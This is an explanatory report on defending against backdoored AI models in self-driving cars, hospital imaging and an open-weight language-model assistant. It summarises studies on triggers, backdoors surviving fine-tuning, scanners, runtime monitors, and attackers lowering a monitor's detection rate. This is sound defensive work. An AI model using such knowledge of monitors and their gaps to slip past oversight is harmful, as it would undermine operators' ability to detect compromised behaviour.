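Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, planted backdoors in four designs of traffic-sign detector, assuming an attacker who controls training. The trigger was a blue square on the sign. They tested the detectors on road photographs with the square edited in and on photographs of signs with a physical square. The table gives averages over three positions of the square.

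| Detector design | Sign disappears, edited photos | Sign disappears, physical square | Wrong label, edited photos | Wrong label, physical square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 96% | 85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 96% | 82% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 92% | 68% |

The physical square worked less often than the one edited into photographs, but it still worked on most signs. A carmaker that tested only edited photographs would overestimate how often the attack succeeds. Even so, relying on the difference for protection would be a mistake.

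An object detector can report two labels for the same sign. In the wrong-label attack, the detectors still reported the correct label on 19% to 44% of signs with the physical square, sometimes alongside the wrong one. A car that stops whenever any box is labelled "stop" would therefore stop correctly despite some attacks, without running the model again. The rule would cause some unnecessary stops, and it wouldn't help when an attack makes the detector miss the sign entirely.

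Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the detectors on 50 or 100 clean images. In most cases, the disappearance backdoor still worked on more than 40% of triggered signs. A carmaker has far more clean images, so longer fine-tuning might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

For the offline scan, the carmaker can use ODSCAN to search for patches that turn stop signs into speed-limit signs. Backdoors that affect the whole scene need a different method, since ODSCAN missed all of them in an earlier comparison. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* introduces one called DistScan. A detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image and discards most of them. DistScan measures each class's share of the candidates on clean images and compares it with that class's share in the training data. It can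 use clean images because backdoor training tends to distort the candidates even when no trigger is present.

If *B* is the list of class shares among the candidates, *R* the list for the training data and *M* the average of the two, the distance between them is

*D* = ½ Σ *Bᵢ* ln(*Bᵢ*/*Mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *Rᵢ* ln(*Rᵢ*/*Mᵢ*)

The scan uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each class's share of the training data with its share of the candidates. The divergence is 0 when the shares match. With two classes, training shares of 90% and 10% and candidate shares of 80% and 20% give a divergence of about 0.01. The scan reports a backdoor if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The direction of the shift is also informative, because a backdoor that relabels signs tends to produce too many candidates of its target class.

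DistScan flagged 204 of 216 backdoored detectors and one of 72 clean ones. Its developers chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on those same models, so a carmaker would probably get somewhat worse results. Further tests on 360 models added attacks on individual objects and two other detector designs. DistScan's mean ROC-AUC in these tests was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. Accuracy also depends on the choice of clean images. For Faster R-CNN on one dataset, it was 96% with images cropped to a single object and 68% with whole photographs.

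The carmaker should run both scans on every release, because neither is enough alone and they work on different principles. It should also compare the compiled architecture with the approved design and inspect the training data. Weight analysis is a weaker choice here because it scores poorly on object detectors.

TRACE, a monitor from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, is the obvious candidate for use during operation. It blends the camera image with 30 different backgrounds and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object changes. Confidence in a real object usually varies with its surroundings, while confidence in a phantom object created by a trigger hardly changes. To find triggers that hide objects, TRACE also pastes a familiar object into the image at random points over 50 more runs and looks for places where the detector suddenly fails to detect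 it.

On a YOLOv5 traffic-sign detector, TRACE had an average ROC-AUC of 0.91 across the attacks tested. STRIP and SCALE-UP, which work on many image classifiers, did about as well as guessing, with scores of 0.54 and 0.47. Stop signs are difficult for TRACE because they are so uniform in shape and colour that a clean detector recognises them against any background, much as a backdoored detector recognises a trigger. TRACE therefore compares suspicious objects with reference pictures and excludes those that match.

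TRACE is too slow to protect a moving car. If the detector takes 25 milliseconds per run, 80 runs take 2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. The earlier stop-sign example left 1.9 seconds for the entire response. The carmaker can instead run TRACE in a data centre on recordings from the fleet. This might reveal a sticker after the first incident and so protect the other cars.

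The car itself needs simpler checks. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, since it makes them reliable. The car can compare each sign with a map, look for contradictory boxes and check the weights in memory block by block. If a check fails, the car slows in stages and prepares to stop. It shouldn't wait for a corrected label, because Ahlers and colleagues tested their correction method only on classifiers.

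This combination leaves several gaps. A temporary stop sign may be missing from the map, and a trigger that hides it produces no contradictory boxes. Attackers who knew how TRACE worked lowered its ROC-AUC to about 0.6, and their backdoors still worked on 58% to 73% of triggered images. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes backdoors that other vehicles' movements can activate in a car whose model also decides how to drive. Scans for patches don't cover these triggers. Smoothing the recorded movements before training helped somewhat, particularly when the target behaviour was sudden braking, but the defences tested were insufficient overall.

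### An imaging model that a hospital buys closed

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model as a closed product can inspect only the images it sends and the readings it receives. But it has time to run checks, and a doctor reads every case.

Many suppliers start from a large medical model that matches images with text. They can adapt it by training a prompt, a short list of numbers placed before class names such as "pneumonia", leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Prompts are easy to share. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a supplier uses a backdoored prompt from a dishonest contractor or a public repository.

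The experiments covered four medical models and six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images, in twelve combinations. Each prompt was trained on 32 images per class, 5% of them poisoned. The trigger combined faint noise with a small patch in the corner of the image. It worked on 82% to 100% of triggered images, and in most combinations the backdoored prompt was about as accurate on clean images as a clean prompt. The largest drop in clean accuracy was from 59% to 47%, on one X-ray dataset.

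Khan and colleagues then tried four filters that alter the image before the model processes it, and a repair that replaces the prompt. The table shows their results averaged over the twelve combinations.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 75% |
| Blurring | 72% | 74% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 66% | 69% |
| Feature squeezing (a smoothing filter) | 81% | 74% |
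| Pixel deflection (moving pixels around) | 64% | 47% |
| Prompt repair | 40% | 77% |

Prompt repair trains a new prompt on a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the suspect one. It gave the best average results, but the attack success rate fell to 5% in one combination and only to 67% in another. Some of the remaining successful attacks may be ordinary mistakes, since an inaccurate model sometimes picks the attacker's label by chance. Khan and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the repair.

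Only the supplier can repair the prompt, so the hospital has to obtain this protection by contract. It should ask where the prompt and any other added parts came from, which scans the supplier ran, and what their error rates were on similar models. The backdoor can survive replacement of the underlying model. When Khan and colleagues moved backdoored prompts and their triggers from one X-ray model, MedCLIP, to another, BioMedCLIP, the attack lost less than 10 percentage points, though moving them in the other direction weakened it considerably. Two products that use the same downloaded prompt may therefore share a backdoor even if their underlying models differ.

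The hospital can also run its own online check by sending each image twice, once as it is and once compressed, and flagging cases where the readings differ. The results of Khan and colleagues give a lower limit for the share of triggered images this would flag. On one set of COVID-19 X-rays, compression cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 55.1%, so at least 44% of triggered images changed label. Across the twelve combinations, that minimum ranged from 9% to 54%. The results don't show how many clean images would also change label, so the hospital needs to measure false alarms on its own scans before choosing this check.

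Controlling the path from the scanner to the model may protect the hospital better. The trigger in this experiment was a digital change to the image, so an attacker would need access to the file. If the scanner signs each image and the model's server verifies the signature, someone who alters the file on the hospital network can't pass it off as the original. A signature doesn't protect against a physical object that appears in the scan.

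The doctor is the fallback if the model is wrong, so it matters whether they read the scan before seeing the model's answer. Suppose a doctor working alone misses 10% of tumours, and a model without a backdoor finds half of those, which reduces the miss rate to 5%. If a trigger makes the model report "no tumour", the miss rate returns to 10%, provided the doctor reads the scan first. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may give it too much weight, and the miss rate could then exceed 10%. The experiment included no doctors, so it doesn't show how often they would notice a wrong reading.

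This arrangement can't catch the tumours that only the model would have found. It also doesn't prevent delays. If the hospital uses the model to decide which scans a doctor reads first, a backdoor can send an urgent case to the end of the queue without changing the final diagnosis. The hospital can limit this delay by setting a maximum waiting time for every scan, regardless of the model's output.

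### An assistant built on an open-weight language model

An assistant for hospital or control-room staff might summarise alarms, look up procedures or write draft notes. The operator downloads the weights, adds an adapter and updates the system often. The operator has full access to the model but usually not to its training data.

The closest experiments described so far used general-purpose models rather than assistants that could read patient records or control equipment, so they don't measure the harm a backdoor could cause in such an assistant. In these experiments, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive later clean training. Iwahana and colleagues also found that fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor working. Their dummy-backdoor repair nearly removes it if the defender has guessed the attacker's goal.

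With frequent updates, false alarms and the risk of missing a backdoor add up, a problem that the car and the hospital mostly avoid. Suppose the operator changes the weights every week, and the scan wrongly flags 5% of clean versions. Over 52 updates, the operator should expect between two and three false alarms and has a 93% chance of at least one. If each version that passes has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a new backdoor, the chance of at least one backdoored version in a year is about 5%. With two updates a year, it is 0.2%.

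The operator can update the model less often by storing facts that change, such as drug lists and plant procedures, in documents that the assistant looks up. The weights then change only when the assistant needs a new ability. Someone still has to control the documents, because they can contain errors or a trigger phrase.

Each time the weights change, the operator should verify the signed release, including templates and settings, and compare the architecture with the published design. It can then run BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, which look for different evidence of a fixed response. Activation matching covers some triggers based on meaning, which the other two scans may miss. The adapter needs its own check, with a classifier trained on adapters for the same base model. These checks may take a day of computing, which is manageable twice a year but difficult every week.

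Scanning public models also creates work for people. Childress and colleagues report that the Guardian scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face in its first six months and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These issues are not confirmed backdoors, so an operator needs someone who can investigate them, or staff will learn to ignore the scanner's flags.

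During operation, ordinary software can check some of the assistant's answers without using the model. If a control room's log contains 14 alarms and the assistant's summary lists 13, a short program can display the missing one. In a hospital, a program can compare a suggested dose with the maximum in the approved drug list. Such checks work whether the problem comes from a backdoor or an ordinary error, and whatever trigger the attacker chose.

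The operator should also limit what the assistant can do. If the assistant can read a valve's position but can't open the valve, its bad advice can cause an accident only if a person acts on it. Commands should go through separate software that permits only a short list of actions, and a qualified person should approve any command that affects patients or equipment. If a check fails, staff go back to the original records and procedures. They need regular practice without the assistant to be able to do this under pressure.

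Bad advice that sounds plausible remains the largest gap in these defences. A program can detect a missing alarm, but it can't easily detect when the assistant has listed the likely causes of a pressure drop in the wrong order. The trigger may be a phrase in a referral letter or the subject of a whole conversation. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are so many possible inputs, and new triggers are so subtle, that traditional detection methods fail. The operator should therefore not use the assistant for decisions that nobody can check in time.

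### What happens when layers combine

Suppose a clean scan leaves a 0.1% chance that a model contains a backdoor, and the monitor misses 10% of triggered inputs. The chance that a backdoor exists and a given triggered input gets past the monitor is

P(backdoor after a clean scan) × P(monitor misses, given that backdoor)

If the scan and the monitor fail independently, the result is 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%. If the same kind of trigger defeats both, the second factor is close to 100% and the result stays near 0.1%.

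Testing the two methods separately can hide this problem. Suppose attackers plant 2,000 backdoors. The same 100 backdoors evade both methods, and each method catches 95% of the other 1,900, so each catches about 90% when tested alone. The scan removes most of the backdoors that the monitor is good at catching, letting through only 95 of them along with the 100 that neither method can detect. If each of these 195 then receives one triggered input, the monitor misses about 5 of the 95 and all of the 100, or 54% of the total. The combined chance is therefore about 0.054%, more than five times the figure for independent failures.

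In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) report a shared gap of this kind. Triggers based on how ordinary objects appear together escaped three defences for object detectors, including an offline trigger search and a run-time monitor. Other pairs complement each other better. ODSCAN missed every backdoor that hides objects throughout a scene, but TRACE had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on an attack of that kind against a traffic-sign detector. The developer should run both layers on the same set of planted backdoors and record the second layer's miss rate on those the first layer misses.

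The 0.01% figure also covers only one triggered input. If the monitor's misses are independent between inputs, an attacker who tries ten inputs has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. Operators who act on the first alarm can stop the attack before the tenth input, so a monitor is much less useful if they review its alarms only once a month.

A fallback that doesn't use the input containing the trigger adds a more independent layer of defence. If a map contains 95% of stop signs and the car stops at every sign on the map, the worst-case failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.005% for a sign chosen at random. But an attacker who knows the map can choose a sign it lacks, which returns the rate to 0.1%. Developers should therefore apply this reduction only to failures whose location nobody has chosen.

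### Spending on suppliers or on detectors

A purchasing manager might reasonably ask why the company should pay for detectors at all, since supplier controls work against every kind of trigger, including those that no scan can find. Among known incidents, Childress and colleagues list a hijacked component in test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, in December 2022, and models containing malware on Hugging Face in February 2024. Unlike a scan of the weights, better control of suppliers and downloads addresses both.

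Experiments by Dunnett and colleagues partly support this view. Attackers who controlled training made the detector miss 60% to 85% of signs with a physical square on them. The best attack that altered only the training data made it miss 8% to 70%, depending on the detector design. A carmaker that trains the detector itself therefore rules out the attack that was more dependable in most designs.

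But the same experiments show that that control leaves gaps. A data-only attack meant to produce a wrong label worked on 80% to 94% of signs with the physical square, though two designs usually reported the correct label as well. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker changed only the labels, so a contractor who only annotates images also counts as a supplier. An honest supplier can also have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

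Supplier controls and scanning multiply each other's effect. If supplier controls cut the share of backdoored models from 1% to 0.1%, the risk remaining after a clean scan also falls about tenfold. A second detector with the same gaps as the first may reduce that risk far less. Supplier controls should therefore usually come before a second detector, but they don't make the first one redundant, especially when a scan takes minutes and an audit takes weeks.

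Which defences a buyer should fund first depends on what it can influence. A carmaker with a cooperative supplier should start by controlling training and annotation. A hospital has little influence over a closed product's supply chain, so it gains more from protecting its image files and having doctors read the scans before seeing the model's output. The operator of an assistant built on a public model can't audit how the model was made, but it can limit the assistant's permissions at little cost.

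A company that is still unsure which defences it needs can test its own controls. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated team that attacks AI models before deployment. Such a team could try to get harmless poisoned labels past the annotation checks in a test copy of the training process, then run the scans on the resulting model. The company could use the number of attacks stopped at each stage to decide where to spend its next budget.
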